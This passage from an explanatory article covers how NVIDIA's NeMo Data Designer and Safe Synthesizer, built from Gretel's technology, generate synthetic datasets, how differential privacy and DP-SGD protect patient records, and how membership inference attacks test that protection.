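For deals between $126.4 million and $505.8 million, the duty to notify also depended on the size of both companies. Gretel's price appears to have fallen within that range, based on NVIDIA's accounts. NVIDIA was clearly large enough, but a company like Gretel, with modest sales and no manufacturing, generally met the size requirement only if it had at least $25.3 million in total assets.

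Gretel may well have had less than $25.3 million in cash. Two years of runway in June 2024 would have left it with about 15 months' worth of money in March 2025. For that to be $25.3 million, Gretel would have had to spend about $20 million a year more than it earned. It would then have had about $40 million in June 2024, having used only about $27 million of the $67 million it raised in its first four and a half years. Spending could have risen that sharply, but a lower cash figure seems more likely. Other assets, such as unpaid customer invoices, could still have brought the total above $25.3 million.

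The companies may have closed the deal without telling any regulator. If they did file, the public wouldn't necessarily know, because US merger filings are confidential. Regulators can still review small deals. NVIDIA's purchase of Run:ai was too small to meet the European Commission's usual thresholds, but the Commission examined it after Italy referred it, and approved it in December 2024. The Justice Department could still investigate the Gretel deal, because US law allows it to challenge a merger of any size, even years after closing.

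## How does software generate a dataset from a description?

Gretel's core product is now NVIDIA's NeMo Data Designer, which generates a dataset from a written specification. The paper *NeMo Data Designer* (Greco, Mulepati and colleagues, 2026), co-written by Gretel co-founder Alex Watson, explains its design. The specification lists the dataset's columns and gives an instruction for filling each one. The software picks each row's subject by random sampling, uses an LLM to write the text, and runs checks to remove bad rows.

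Take again the bank that wants a customer chatbot. The figures, rules and messages in this example are all illustrative.

### Describing the columns

The bank's developers start by listing the columns, either in Python or in a simple text format.

| Column | Filled by | Instruction |
|---|---|---|
| Age | Sampler | A whole number from 18 to 90 |
| Product | Sampler | One of six products, with odds that depend on age |
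| Mood | Sampler | Calm 50%, worried 30%, angry 20% |
| Sample message | Seed data | One of 300 real messages without personal details |
| Rules | Lookup | The bank's fees and time limits for the product |
| Situation | LLM | Invent a problem this customer might have with the product |
| Question | LLM | Write the customer's message, in this mood and in the style of the sample |
| Answer | LLM | Answer the question using only the rules |
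| Rule check | Python function | Pass or fail |
| Score | LLM judge | 1 to 5, with a reason |

The software can fill in age, product and mood without an LLM. It uses samplers, short pieces of ordinary code that draw values at random with odds the developers choose. If they set "angry" to 20% and generate 12,500 rows, about 2,500 customers will be angry, and the count will rarely be off by more than 100. The odds can depend on another column, so the developers can limit student accounts to customers under 30. NVIDIA's *Columns*, a page of the tool's documentation, also lists samplers for dates, measurements that follow a bell curve, and fictional people with names and demographic details.

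The software generates the situation, question and answer with one LLM call each. The developers write one prompt for each of these columns, with placeholders that refer to other columns. The prompt for the question might be "Write a message from a customer aged *age* who feels *mood* about this problem: *situation*." The software fills in the placeholders for each row before sending the prompt, so the model gets a different request each time.

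Splitting the work into several calls also makes the parts fit together better. In *Engineering an Enterprise-Grade Text-to-SQL Dataset with NeMo Data Designer*, Nathawani, Meyer and Van Segbroeck describe a 2026 project to generate plain-English requests, databases and matching SQL queries. When they asked for all three in one prompt, the queries often used tables that didn't exist.

The placeholders also determine the order in which the software generates the columns, regardless of how the developers listed them. The software can't write a question until it has the situation and the mood, and it can't write an answer until it has the question and the rules. To find the order, it maps the columns, with an arrow from each one to those that use it. If two columns refer to each other, it rejects the specification before generating anything.

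Within those limits, the software does as much work in parallel as possible. It can start generating one row's answer before another row has a question. It also saves finished groups of rows so that an interrupted job can resume.

The sample messages are seed data, existing examples that give the generator a starting point. They supply spellings, lengths and phrasings that an LLM might not produce unprompted. *Generative Data Refinement* (2025) gives some support for this. It compared 10,000 examples from each of three datasets: real texts, texts of the same kind that an LLM had rewritten to remove toxic content, and conversations that an LLM had invented. The rewritten texts were far more diverse than the invented conversations and slightly more diverse than the real texts. However, rewriting a real text stays much closer to the source than borrowing its style does, so the bank should expect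 a smaller benefit.

Seed data also creates a privacy risk. If the LLM runs on another company's computers, every prompt sends the sample messages outside the bank, and the model may copy details from them into its output. The developers therefore have to remove personal details before they start.

### Checking each row

A validator checks a generated value against fixed rules. Data Designer can check Python and SQL with linters, programs that look for errors in code without running it. NVIDIA's *Validators* also describes validators that use custom Python functions or outside checking services. A validator returns a pass or fail, usually with a message explaining the problem.

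The bank's validator is a custom function. It finds every sum of money and time limit in the answer, and it fails the row if any of them isn't in the rules for that product. It also fails any answer that asks for a PIN or password.

An LLM judge then scores qualities that a fixed rule can't easily check, such as whether the answer deals with the customer's actual problem. The judge gets the question, the answer, the rules and a written scoring guide. The bank keeps rows that pass the rule check and score at least 4 out of 5.

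It's best to check generated data with code wherever code can give a definite answer. For example, Nathawani and colleagues found that LLM judges can't reliably detect syntax errors in SQL, while a linter finds them with little compute.

### Previewing, revising and running in full

Before paying for thousands of rows, the developers generate ten as a preview. Four of the ten are about a card that doesn't work abroad. The prompt for the situation contains only the customer's age and product, so the LLM keeps generating the same obvious problem.

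The developers add a column called "reason for contact", which a sampler fills from a list of 20 reasons for each product. They include the reason in the situation prompt, preview again and get more varied situations. They can then generate the full dataset from the same specification by changing the number of rows.

A ten-row preview is enough to reveal common faults but not rare ones. A fault that affects 2% of rows has only an 18% chance of appearing in ten rows, but a 98% chance of appearing in 200. A larger preview is therefore worth the small amount of extra computation, provided somebody reads it.

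Two finished rows might look like this. The developers have told the software to leave out the rules and sample messages, which they needed only during generation.

| Column | Row A | Row B |
|---|---|---|
| Age | 23 | 71 |
| Product | Debit card | Fixed-term savings account |
| Mood | Worried | Angry |
| Reason for contact | Card not working | Unexpected fee |
| Situation | The card fails in a café on the first day of a trip to Lisbon | The bank charged a fee for an early withdrawal |
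| Question | "hi my card wont work in lisbon and ive got no cash on me, have you blocked it??" | "I took out my own money and you charged me $25. Nobody mentioned a fee. I want it back." |
| Answer | "I'm sorry, that's a stressful start to a trip. We sometimes block a card when it's first used abroad. You can unblock it in the app, and it should work within 10 minutes." | "I'm sorry the fee came as a surprise. We charge $25 for withdrawals before the end of the term, but we'll refund it once if you ask within 30 days. Would you like me to request that?" |
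| Rule check | Pass | Pass |
| Score | 5 | 4: correct, but doesn't say when the refund will arrive |

If 80% of rows pass both checks, the bank needs 12,500 attempts to get 10,000 good rows. Each attempt takes three generation calls and one scoring call, so the run takes 50,000 calls. At an average of 800 tokens per call and a price of $1 per million tokens, it would cost $40, far less than the developers' time.

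The bank could skip the judge for rows that have already failed the rule check, which would avoid at most 2,500 of the 50,000 calls.

### Why not ask a chatbot for 10,000 examples?

A chatbot can't write 10,000 conversations in one reply, so the bank would have to send the same request over and over. The model would sample from the same likely continuations each time, so many of the conversations would be near-duplicates.

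*Artificial Hivemind* (Jiang, Chai and colleagues, 2025) measured this kind of repetition in 25 models. Each model answered 100 open-ended requests 50 times. The requests were based on what real users had asked, such as writing a motto for a social media page. The paper scored how similar the answers were in meaning, with 1 for identical texts. In 79% of cases, one model's 50 answers to a request had an average similarity above 0.8. Answers from different models to the same request averaged between 0.71 and 0.82, so switching between chatbots wouldn't reduce the repetition much.

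These scores probably make the problem look worse than it is. Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues (2026), in *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?*, point out that two answers to the same request share a topic and a format, so they will look alike even if the ideas differ. Between 20% and 32% of answer pairs with different ideas also scored above 0.8, depending on how the researchers separated the ideas. Still, there was plenty of repetition. When they asked 15 newer models for a metaphor about time, 50 times each, 80.5% of the answers compared time to a river. (People might well do the same, as neither study has a human comparison.)

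Telling the model to be more original doesn't clearly solve this. Schaeffer and colleagues tried five rewordings of the prompt across 12 topics, including one that asked the model to avoid what most models would write. The answers became more varied by the similarity measures, but the effective number of ideas per topic, which gives common ideas more weight than rare ones, rose only from 3.3 to about 4.0 with the best rewordings. That increase could easily be due to chance.

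A sampler avoids this by supplying the variety from outside the model. The LLM doesn't have to invent an angry 71-year-old who has paid an unexpected fee, because the prompt already describes one. The developers also control the proportions of ages and moods, whereas a chatbot would produce whatever mix it tends towards.

Researchers had tested the idea before Data Designer existed. *Large Language Model as Attributed Training Data Generator* (2023) compared simple prompts, which gave only the category of text to write, with prompts that also specified attributes such as length and style. The prompts with attributes produced equally useful training data for 5% of the ChatGPT query cost.

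Even when prompts include attributes, the data they produce is still less diverse than real data, according to *Multi-Sample Prompting and Actor-Critic Prompt Optimization for Diverse Synthetic Data Generation* (2025). In the paper's experiments, asking for several examples in one prompt consistently increased diversity, so a chatbot user who asks for 20 questions at once gets a more varied set than one who asks for a single question 20 times.

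The number of attributes also matters. In July 2026 NVIDIA described using Data Designer to generate 50,000 financial news headlines, with a sampler choosing one of 13 categories for each. A second program then removed 65% of the headlines because they were at least 90% similar to another. One likely reason is that each category averaged about 3,800 headlines, all generated from essentially the same prompt.

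The bank's revised specification has up to 8,760 combinations of age, product and reason for contact, so the bank would make fewer than two attempts per combination. The results will vary less than that number suggests, because an LLM will probably give a 41-year-old and a 42-year-old much the same problems. The bank would still need to remove near-duplicates, but it should lose far fewer rows than before.

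NVIDIA eventually got 502,536 distinct headlines in 82 rounds. After each round, it put some of the most unusual headlines into the next prompt as examples, and it compared every new headline with all the earlier ones. It generated about 2.87 million headlines and discarded 82% of them, which took roughly six days on a machine with eight GPUs. The experiment shows that one sampled column isn't enough, but not how much that column helped, since NVIDIA didn't report a run without it.

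### How much do the checks remove?

The bank's 80% pass rate may be too high for harder tasks. Nathawani and colleagues generated 300,000 SQL examples, using samplers to cover 60 industries, about 700 topics and 100 combinations of writing style. They kept an example only if the query had no syntax errors and five LLM judges gave it at least 3 out of 4 on all 15 criteria. Of the 300,000 examples, 96,500 passed, or 32%. At that rate, the bank would need about 31,000 attempts and 124,000 calls to get its 10,000 rows.

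Greco and colleagues report an even lower yield for examples of an AI agent searching the web. They started with 50,000 chains of linked facts, turned them into 24,000 questions and ended up with about 7,000 usable searches, or 14% of the number of chains.

In the headlines project, by contrast, simple rules about length and garbled text removed fewer than 1% of headlines, and nearly all the discarded headlines were near-duplicates. The most useful check depends on the data, because SQL queries can easily be wrong, while the main difficulty with short headlines is keeping them distinct.

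A high rejection rate shows that a filter is strict, but not that it keeps the right rows. Nathawani and colleagues don't report how often human experts agreed with the judges. They also acknowledge that their checks don't establish whether a query returns the right result, and suggest running the queries on a real database next.

Filtering can also change the proportions the samplers set. Suppose the bank's angry conversations are harder to write well, so only 60% of them pass, compared with 85% of the rest. The overall pass rate is still 80%, but angry customers fall from 20% of the attempts to 15% of the finished dataset. To get back to 20%, the developers would have to set the sampler to about 26%. Greco and colleagues warn that filtering can remove difficult and rare cases in this way, and they recommend inspecting the rejected rows as well as the accepted ones.

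The headlines project had a similar problem. NVIDIA adjusted the category weights after every round, but the catch-all category "Other" was still too common at the end.

### Fluent but false answers

An LLM can write a polite, confident answer that gives the wrong fee. NVIDIA's *How to Build License-Compliant Synthetic Data Pipelines for AI Model Distillation* deliberately produces errors like this by telling the model to make up answers in about half of the rows. One such answer described a cashmere sweater as containing merino wool and recycled nylon and being suitable for hiking. The judge, which had the product description, rated the answer "partially accurate" and listed the invented details.

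This single example doesn't show how often a judge would notice. A filter that accepted "partially accurate" answers would also have let it through.

In the bank's dataset, the rule check catches any fee or deadline that isn't in the rules. It would miss a false statement without a number, such as a promise that any branch can unblock a card, or a real fee applied to the wrong situation. The judge may catch both, but only if it has the bank's rules. Without them, it can assess little more than whether the answer sounds plausible.

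### Implausible combinations

If the samplers worked independently, some 19-year-olds would have pension accounts. NVIDIA's *Designing Nemotron-Personas* gives the more extreme example of a three-year-old surgeon who has been married for 30 years. The best protection is to make each column's odds depend on earlier columns, because this prevents bad rows before the bank pays for any LLM calls. A validator can reject combinations that the developers thought to forbid, and a preview may reveal ones they missed.

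To generate realistic people, Data Designer can draw on profiles that NVIDIA built from census statistics. LLMs do this poorly on their own. In a test that Greco and colleagues mention, one failed to match even the age distribution of the US population.

The census-based profiles have gaps too. NVIDIA acknowledges that its US version assumes people of the same education, age and sex are equally likely to have a given occupation wherever they live, so it could put too many fishermen in Kansas. This won't matter much for a bank's chatbot, but it could matter for data about local job markets.

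*Attributes as Textual Genes* (2025) argues that constraining an LLM with a long list of attributes can make it harder for the LLM to reflect real-world patterns. For example, an LLM given 15 conditions may write a message that meets all of them but that no customer would send.

### A judge that shares the generator's errors

An LLM judge is least useful when it makes the same mistakes as the model that wrote the answer. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that judges marked wrong answers as correct when they would have made the same mistake. They also tended to overrate models from their own provider.

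Greco and colleagues advise using a different model as the judge where possible. Choosing one from another company may help the bank less than it expects. Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, asked leading models from OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI to pick the better of two responses. The three were right 91–93% of the time, but they made the same mistakes 7.7 times as often as they would have if their errors were independent. Leading models from different providers shared about as many errors as models from the same provider.

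Adding more judges has the same weakness. If the errors of *n* judges have an average correlation of *ρ*, their votes carry about as much information as those of *n* / (1 + (*n* − 1)*ρ*) independent judges. Hossain and colleagues found a correlation of 0.21 among ten judges based on smaller open models, which made the ten equivalent to only about 3.5 independent judges.

Leading models and smaller open ones shared few errors, so the bank could get a more independent check by adding a smaller model. But the smaller models were much less accurate, picking the better response only about two-thirds of the time.

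The rule check is a better safeguard because it compares the answer with the bank's own rules instead of relying on a model's judgement. For everything the rules don't cover, bank staff should score a few hundred rows and check how often the judge's scores match theirs. The bank should also avoid grading the finished chatbot with a model related to the generator, since *Preference Leakage* (2025) warns that this can inflate the scores.

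### Stereotypes

The LLM may write most of the bank's older customers as people who can't use the app. The samplers don't prevent this, because they set the customer's age but not how the LLM portrays a 71-year-old. Simple prompts are no safer. The 2023 study of attributes found significant biases, including a regional one, in the data they produced.

In the prompts for its fictional people, NVIDIA tells the model to avoid stereotypes, but the company doesn't report a test of how well this instruction works.

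Stereotypes are hard to catch with the usual checks because each row can be reasonable on its own. Some 71-year-olds struggle with banking apps, so neither the rule check nor the judge should reject a row about one. The developers can see the problem only by comparing groups, for example by counting how many customers over 70 and how many under 40 have trouble with the app. Ten preview rows are far too few for this, but several hundred could reveal a large difference.

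If the developers find one, they can add a sampled column for how comfortable the customer is with technology. They could base the odds of each value on the bank's records of who uses the app, so the LLM would no longer have to infer that comfort from the customer's age.

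## How can a model make a shareable version of a private table?

NVIDIA's *About Generating Safe Synthetic Data* recommends NeMo Safe Synthesizer for a hospital with 12,000 patient records that it can't share. Safe Synthesizer makes a synthetic version of an existing table, while Data Designer suits developers who have little or no data.

In its August 2024 guide to patient data, Gretel replaced personal details and then fine-tuned a model on the records, according to Plushcap (2024). Safe Synthesizer does the same, then generates new rows, throws out the malformed ones and scores the result. Users can also turn on differential privacy, a mathematical limit on how much one person's data can change the output.

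The hospital, its patients and their details are invented for illustration.

### Replacing names and addresses

The table below shows one patient's row before and after the first step, followed by two rows that the finished model might generate.

| Column | Original | After replacement | Generated row A | Generated row B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Name | Maria Ortega | Erica Lang | Joan Pell | Nina Ross |
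| Age | 34 | 34 | 67 | 34 |
| Town | Millbrook | Millbrook | Ashford | Millbrook |
| Smoker | No | No | Yes | No |
| Diagnosis | Thymic carcinoma | Thymic carcinoma | Lung cancer | Thymic carcinoma |
| Tumour size | 41 mm | 41 mm | 26 mm | 40 mm |
| Doctor's note | "Maria runs the town bakery. Cough for six weeks." | "Erica runs the town bakery. Cough for six weeks." | "Joan has smoked for 40 years. Short of breath." | "Nina runs a bakery. Cough for two months." |

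The software uses a small detection model to find PII in free text, such as the doctor's notes, and can use an LLM to identify columns that hold one kind of detail, such as phone numbers. The hospital can replace each item with a tag, a code or a realistic substitute. Realistic substitutes let the fine-tuned model learn what a name looks like without being trained on Maria's real name.

This protects only the details that the software finds and that the hospital has told it to replace. The default list in NVIDIA's *PII Replacement* includes names, addresses, phone numbers, emails, and tax and card numbers. It leaves out ages, dates, ethnicity and medical record numbers, so the hospital would have to add those.

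Towns are on the default list, but this hospital has chosen to keep them because its researchers want to know where illnesses occur. That leaves Maria exposed, because she may be the only 34-year-old in Millbrook with thymic carcinoma, a rare chest tumour, and a local newspaper may have covered a fundraiser for her treatment. Anyone who matches the article to the table learns the rest of her record. *How to DP-fy Your Data*, a 2026 survey by Ponomareva, Xu and colleagues, calls simple anonymisation a fragile defence, partly because of attacks like this, which link anonymised data to outside information. The bakery in the doctor's note is another clue, and it isn't one of the listed kinds of PII.

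The setup can also leak personal data. The column classifier uses a model on NVIDIA's servers by default, and NVIDIA's *NeMo Safe Synthesizer Tutorial* tells users to get an access key from the NVIDIA Build service. But NVIDIA's *NeMo Safe Synthesizer* warns users not to submit personal data to that service. A hospital should therefore connect the classifier to a model on its own computers. If it only skips the key, the software still runs, but it detects personal data less well and records the problem in a log that staff need to check.

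### Training a model on the rows

Next, the software writes each row as text, such as *{"age": 34, "town": "Millbrook", "smoker": "No"}*, with an entry for each column. An LLM can then learn the table the way it learns any other text, by predicting what comes next. If smokers tend to have larger tumours, the model learns to give larger sizes a higher probability after "smoker: Yes". Nobody has to specify that relationship in advance, and the same model can handle numbers, categories and doctors' notes.

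Each record has to fit within the amount of text the model can process at once. NVIDIA's *Tabular Fine-Tuning* therefore recommends the method for tables with fewer than 30 columns.

Safe Synthesizer fine-tunes the model with LoRA (low-rank adaptation), which leaves the original model unchanged and trains a small set of added weights, called an adapter. Most of an LLM's weights sit in large grids of numbers. A grid with 2,048 rows and 2,048 columns holds about 4.2 million weights. LoRA adds the product of two thin grids to it, one of 2,048 by 16 and the other of 16 by 2,048. The product has the same shape as the original grid, but training adjusts only 65,536 numbers, or 1.6% as many. (The width of 16 is an example, and users can choose another.)

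The default model, SmolLM3, has 3 billion parameters. NVIDIA's *Running Safe Synthesizer* reports tests in which the larger Mistral model took about twice as long as SmolLM3 and produced about 6% more valid rows, with a similar overall quality score.

LoRA saves memory and time but isn't a privacy measure, because even a small adapter can memorise an unusual patient's record. The hospital should guard the adapter file about as carefully as the records themselves.

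### Generating and checking new rows

The model generates the synthetic table by writing new rows one piece at a time. The software checks that each row has the right columns and types of value, so it rejects a row with no diagnosis, or with "large" where the tumour size should be a number. It continues until it has enough valid rows, but stops early if too many consecutive batches are mostly invalid.

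The hospital can instead force the model to follow the table's format, which produces fewer invalid rows but usually makes the valid ones less realistic.

These checks don't protect privacy. Row B in the example is well formed, but it's nearly a copy of Maria's record. NVIDIA's *Private by Design* says the generated rows have "no one-to-one mapping" to the originals. That describes the method fairly, since the software doesn't take Maria's row and alter it, but a model that has memorised her row can still reproduce it. NVIDIA's own *What Is Synthetic Tabular Data?* warns that naive generation can accidentally reproduce real records.

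NVIDIA's *Data Synthesis* says that generating synthetic data is enough by itself for "a high level of privacy protection", and the software leaves differential privacy off by default. But a survey by Ponomareva and colleagues calls the belief that synthetic data is inherently private "a common and dangerous misconception". The survey's argument is stronger for patients like Maria, though generation probably does protect a typical 67-year-old smoker, whose record resembles hundreds of others.

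### Scoring the result

The software finishes by giving the synthetic table two scores out of 10. The quality score compares the real and synthetic versions of each column, the correlations between columns, and the length and meaning of any free text. A weaker link between smoking and tumour size would show up in the correlations. But losing all 20 patients with a rare tumour would barely lower the score, because they make up only 0.17% of the real table.

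NVIDIA's *Evaluation* describes the privacy score as the average of two tests. One simulates 360 membership inference attacks, which try to work out whether a given record was in the training data. The software holds back 5% of the table from training for comparison. The other test tries to predict a sensitive column from the other columns. NVIDIA calls a table that scores 8 or more "ready for external sharing", although a high score shows only that these two kinds of attack did badly.

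The software also counts how many real personal details reappear in the synthetic table, but it leaves this count out of the privacy score, so the hospital has to check the count separately.

### The definition of differential privacy

Suppose the hospital trains the model twice, once on the full table and once without Maria's row. Training involves random choices, so each version could lead to many possible models. Differential privacy requires the chances of ending up with any given result to be nearly the same in both cases. NVIDIA's *Differential Privacy* writes the condition as:

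P[*M*(*D*₁) ∈ *S*] ≤ exp(*ε*) × P[*M*(*D*₂) ∈ *S*] + *δ*

Here *M* is the training process, and *D*₁ and *D*₂ are any two datasets that differ in one record. *S* is any set of possible outcomes, such as "models that often generate a 34-year-old in Millbrook with thymic carcinoma". The probability of getting such a model with Maria in the data can be at most exp(*ε*) times the probability without her, plus a small allowance *δ* (delta). The same limit must hold with the datasets swapped, and for every other patient.

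Random noise can achieve this for a single published number. Suppose 4,800 of the hospital's patients smoke, and the hospital wants to publish that count. Adding or removing one person changes it by at most 1. If the hospital adds random noise that averages about 1 in size, drawn from a suitable distribution, the published figure satisfies the definition with an epsilon of 1. A reader who sees 4,801 can't tell whether the extra smoker is a real patient or noise, and the figure is still accurate enough for any medical purpose.

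### What does epsilon mean?

Epsilon limits how much an attacker can learn about whether Maria is in the data. By Bayes' rule, seeing the output multiplies the attacker's odds that she is in the data by the probability of that output if she is, divided by its probability if she isn't. Ignoring delta, differential privacy caps this ratio at exp(*ε*).

An attacker who starts at even odds can therefore become at most exp(*ε*) / (1 + exp(*ε*)) certain. That limit is 73% (2.72 / 3.72) at an epsilon of 1 and 99.97% (2,981 / 2,982) at an epsilon of 8. The third column below is for an attacker who starts with a 1% suspicion, and the last column is based on NVIDIA's *Differential Privacy Tutorial*.

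| Epsilon | Maximum certainty, starting at 50% | Maximum certainty, starting at 1% | NVIDIA's guidance |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 73% | 2.7% | "Very strong"; bottom of the range for medical data |
| 3 | 95% | 17% | Top of the range for medical data |
| 8 | 99.97% | 97% | "Moderate"; the default once differential privacy is on |
| 12 | 99.9994% | 99.9% | "Weak"; top of the suggested starting range |

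NVIDIA's tutorial gives inconsistent advice. It recommends an epsilon of 1 to 3 for medical and financial data, but it also tells users to start between 8 and 12 "for most use cases", and it calls part of that range weak. A hospital that accepted the default of 8 would get almost no formal privacy guarantee.

An epsilon of 8 may still be useful in practice. The percentages are upper limits that hold even against an attacker who knows every other patient's record and can watch each step of training. Somebody who receives only the synthetic table will usually learn much less. But an epsilon of 1 gives the hospital a meaningful proof of privacy even against that attacker, while at 8 it is relying on real attackers being weaker.

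Delta covers the possibility that the guarantee fails. Safe Synthesizer sets it to 1/*n*^1.2 by default, where *n* is the number of training records. For this hospital, that is about 1 in 78,500, and it applies to each of the 12,000 patients. A program that published each patient's full record with a probability of delta, and otherwise published nothing, would satisfy the definition with an epsilon of zero but have a 14% chance of exposing at least one patient. NVIDIA's worked example on traffic accidents uses a much stricter 1/*n*², which would cut that chance to less than 0.01%. A smaller delta is safer, but the method that Safe Synthesizer uses doesn't fail in this all-or-nothing way, so the looser default is less alarming than the example suggests.

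### How to train a model with differential privacy

In ordinary training, the software computes a gradient for each batch of records. The gradient lists how a small change to each adapter weight would affect the model's prediction error. The software then adjusts the weights to reduce that error. Maria's record is unusual, so the model predicts it badly, and her row can change the weights a lot. Over many passes, this can lead the model to memorise her record.

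Differentially private stochastic gradient descent (DP-SGD) limits that pull and then hides it:

1. The software calculates a separate gradient for each record in the batch.
2. It clips any gradient that is too long. Length here means the square root of the sum of the squared entries, and the default limit is 1. If Maria's gradient has a length of 5, the software multiplies every entry by 0.2. An ordinary patient's gradient of length 0.8 stays as it is.
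3. It adds the clipped gradients together and adds random noise to every entry. The noise follows a bell curve whose width depends on the clipping limit, because that limit is the most any one record can contribute.
4. It divides the total by the batch size and updates the adapter.
5. It tracks the privacy spent over all the steps, so that the total stays within the chosen epsilon and delta.

Before training starts, the software chooses the amount of noise based on the privacy target, the number of steps, and the sizes of the table and the batches. More steps require more noise, because each one reveals a little about the patients in its batch. But the total revealed grows more slowly than the number of steps, roughly with its square root.

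Clipping works only if each patient's contribution is separate. Safe Synthesizer can pack up to ten records or groups of records into one training example when differential privacy is off, but only one when it is on, because the software couldn't limit Maria's share of a gradient computed for ten patients at once.

Larger batches reduce the damage from noise. The noise goes into each batch's total once, so the same amount of noise affects the average about 16 times less with 256 records than with 16. The actual improvement is slightly smaller because larger batches use each patient's record more often and so need somewhat more noise.

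### What the guarantee covers

Once the hospital has trained the model with differential privacy, it can generate as many rows as it likes with no further loss of privacy, as *Rethinking Anonymity Claims in Synthetic Data Generation* (2026) explains. Recipients can also analyse the rows however they want, because no transformation of a private output can weaken its guarantee, according to Google Research's *Protecting users with differentially private synthetic training data*. The guarantee doesn't cover Safe Synthesizer's evaluation report, which the software calculates from the real records without noise, so the hospital should not share the report.

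Training a second model on the same patients weakens the privacy guarantee. Two releases with epsilons of 6 and 1 have a combined epsilon of 7. NVIDIA's tutorial makes this calculation for three models, but it wrongly counts the first one, trained without differential privacy, as zero. Without differential privacy, epsilon has no upper limit, so if the hospital released output from all three models, there would be no overall privacy guarantee.

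The guarantee also depends on what counts as one record. Suppose the hospital's table had a row for each visit instead of each patient, and Maria had visited eight times. An epsilon of 1 per row would allow an epsilon of up to 8 for Maria, which raises the attacker's maximum certainty from 73% to 99.97%. Safe Synthesizer protects single rows by default. To protect whole patients, the hospital has to specify which column identifies them.

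Differential privacy doesn't hide facts about patients as a group. If the synthetic table correctly shows that smokers have larger tumours, an insurer can use that against any smoker, including one who has never visited the hospital.

### What does the protection cost?

Noise makes training slower and the results less accurate. NVIDIA puts the slowdown at two to four times in one guide and two to three times in another. It warns that an epsilon below 1 makes the data significantly less useful. Differential privacy also makes the model worse at following the table's format, so in its accident example, which uses 26,250 records, NVIDIA forces the model to follow the format to get more valid rows.

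NVIDIA's documentation doesn't quantify the loss of quality. In one tutorial, users generate synthetic clothing reviews without differential privacy, then with it at epsilon values of 6 and 1, but they must compare the results themselves.

In Gretel's experiments, differential privacy lowered the quality of synthetic tables but had little effect on the quality of synthetic text. In a November post, Manoel and Ramaswamy (2024) described fine-tuning with differential privacy for tables with several types of column. According to Plushcap's summary, the privacy score rose and the quality score fell, but the summary does not give the size of either change. Gretel had earlier tested clinical notes and everyday dialogues, and models trained with differential privacy scored about as well on text quality as those trained without it, according to Plushcap's *Generate Differentially Private Synthetic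 Text with Gretel GPT*.

The text result may overstate the quality of the synthetic notes. NVIDIA's current text scores compare average lengths and overall meaning. If Gretel's score worked the same way, it would miss many errors that matter to a doctor, such as a drug paired with the wrong illness.

MOSTLY AI, a rival vendor, reports that turning on differential privacy for a table of census data increased training time from 3 minutes to 12 and produced an epsilon of 2.51, with only a slight loss of accuracy. At that epsilon, an attacker who started at even odds could become at most 92% certain, a much stronger guarantee than NVIDIA's default. However, MOSTLY AI was testing its own product, and census tables are easier to synthesize than hospital records with free-text notes.

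LLMs may not be the best choice for a table without free text. Ponomareva and colleagues find that an older family of methods still dominates private tabular data. These methods choose important combinations of columns, such as smoking and diagnosis, and count how many patients have each combination of values. They then add noise to the counts and build a synthetic table that matches the noisy counts. Gretel offered a separate model, Tabular DP, for tables with only numbers and categories. The main advantage of a fine-tuned LLM is that it can also handle the doctors' notes.

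### Why small tables and rare patients lose most

Each patient has more influence in a small table, so the software needs more noise to hide each one. With 12,000 patients and batches of 256, each patient appears in about 2% of the batches. With only 1,000 patients, each would appear in about 26%, and the software would need much more noise to stay within the same epsilon. Cutting the batch size to 21 would bring that back to about 2%, but the same noise would then have about 12 times as much effect on each batch's average.

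NVIDIA recommends at least 1,000 records without differential privacy and 10,000 with it. The hospital in Cretu's example, with 1,000 patients who have a certain cancer, would have a tenth of the number recommended for differential privacy. If the table is too small for the chosen epsilon, the software may fail to find a workable noise level. NVIDIA's *Synthetic Data Quality* suggests adding records or raising epsilon, but a hospital can rarely find more patients on demand. The tutorial suggests an epsilon of 10 to 12 for tables of 5,000 to 10,000 records. Small tables therefore tend to get weaker privacy guarantees, even though the patients in them are often easier to identify.

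Fine-tuning may also be the wrong method for small datasets. Google Research's *Generating synthetic data with differentially private LLM inference* compared it with a technique that applies differential privacy while the model is writing, instead of during training. With 1,000 news articles, the technique's synthetic examples helped another model classify articles with 80.1% accuracy, compared with 68.1% for fine-tuning. With plenty of data, the best fine-tuning methods did much better than the alternative.

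Rare patients have the same problem in a large table. A batch of 256 contains about 102 smokers, and their gradients can add up to as much as 102 in a shared direction. If the noise in that direction is typically about 1, the model will still learn what the smokers have in common. Maria's clipped gradient can contribute at most 1, so the noise can easily cancel it. The model will probably learn that smokers have larger tumours but miss thymic carcinoma.

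No algorithm can fully avoid this when epsilon is small. If five patients have a disease, removing all five can change the probability of any result by a factor of at most exp(5*ε*), again ignoring delta. At an epsilon of 0.1, that factor is only 1.65, so the synthetic table has to look much the same whether or not the disease occurs at the hospital. At an epsilon of 8, the formula allows almost any difference, so the table can preserve both the rare disease and the details that identify Maria.

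The hospital can reduce the loss by grouping rare diagnoses before training, for example by recording thymic carcinoma as "other chest tumour". More patients would then share the category, so the model would have more examples to learn from and Maria would be harder to pick out. But researchers studying thymic carcinoma would still need the real records.

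## How well does synthetic data protect the people behind it?

The simplest argument that synthetic data is safe is that its rows don't describe real people. NVIDIA makes a version of this argument in its introduction to synthetic tables, claiming that the tables behave like real data "while guaranteeing privacy" because they contain no personally identifiable information. By this reasoning, nobody could learn anything about Maria Ortega, the hospital patient with a rare chest tumour, from a table that doesn't include her.

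Two months before the acquisition, Gretel's own researchers had rejected the argument in *Synthetic Data Privacy Metrics* (Steier, Ramaswamy and colleagues, 2025). They wrote that synthetic data isn't always private just because its records don't match real ones one-to-one. Maria's record can influence what the model generates, and so reveal that she was in the data, even if no synthetic row copies hers.

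Counting exact copies of real records is a poor test of privacy. A match doesn't prove that the model memorised anyone, because two people can have the same values in every column. *An Energy-Driven Framework for Privacy-Aware Synthetic Data Generation* (2026) notes that finding no matches doesn't establish privacy either.

### What a membership inference attack measures

Researchers usually test privacy with a membership inference attack, an attempt to work out whether a given person's record was in a model's training data. The attacker typically knows most or all of the record already and wants to learn only whether it was used. That alone can be sensitive. If a hospital trains a model only on cancer patients, learning that someone's record was used reveals their diagnosis. The test is also useful because data that resists these attacks should also resist more damaging ones, such as attempts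 to reconstruct a whole record.

In a typical experiment, the researchers toss a coin to decide whether to include the target's record in the training data. They then train the generator and give the attacker the synthetic table. Stronger attackers first train their own copies of the generator, called shadow models, on similar data with and without the target's record, to learn how it changes the output.

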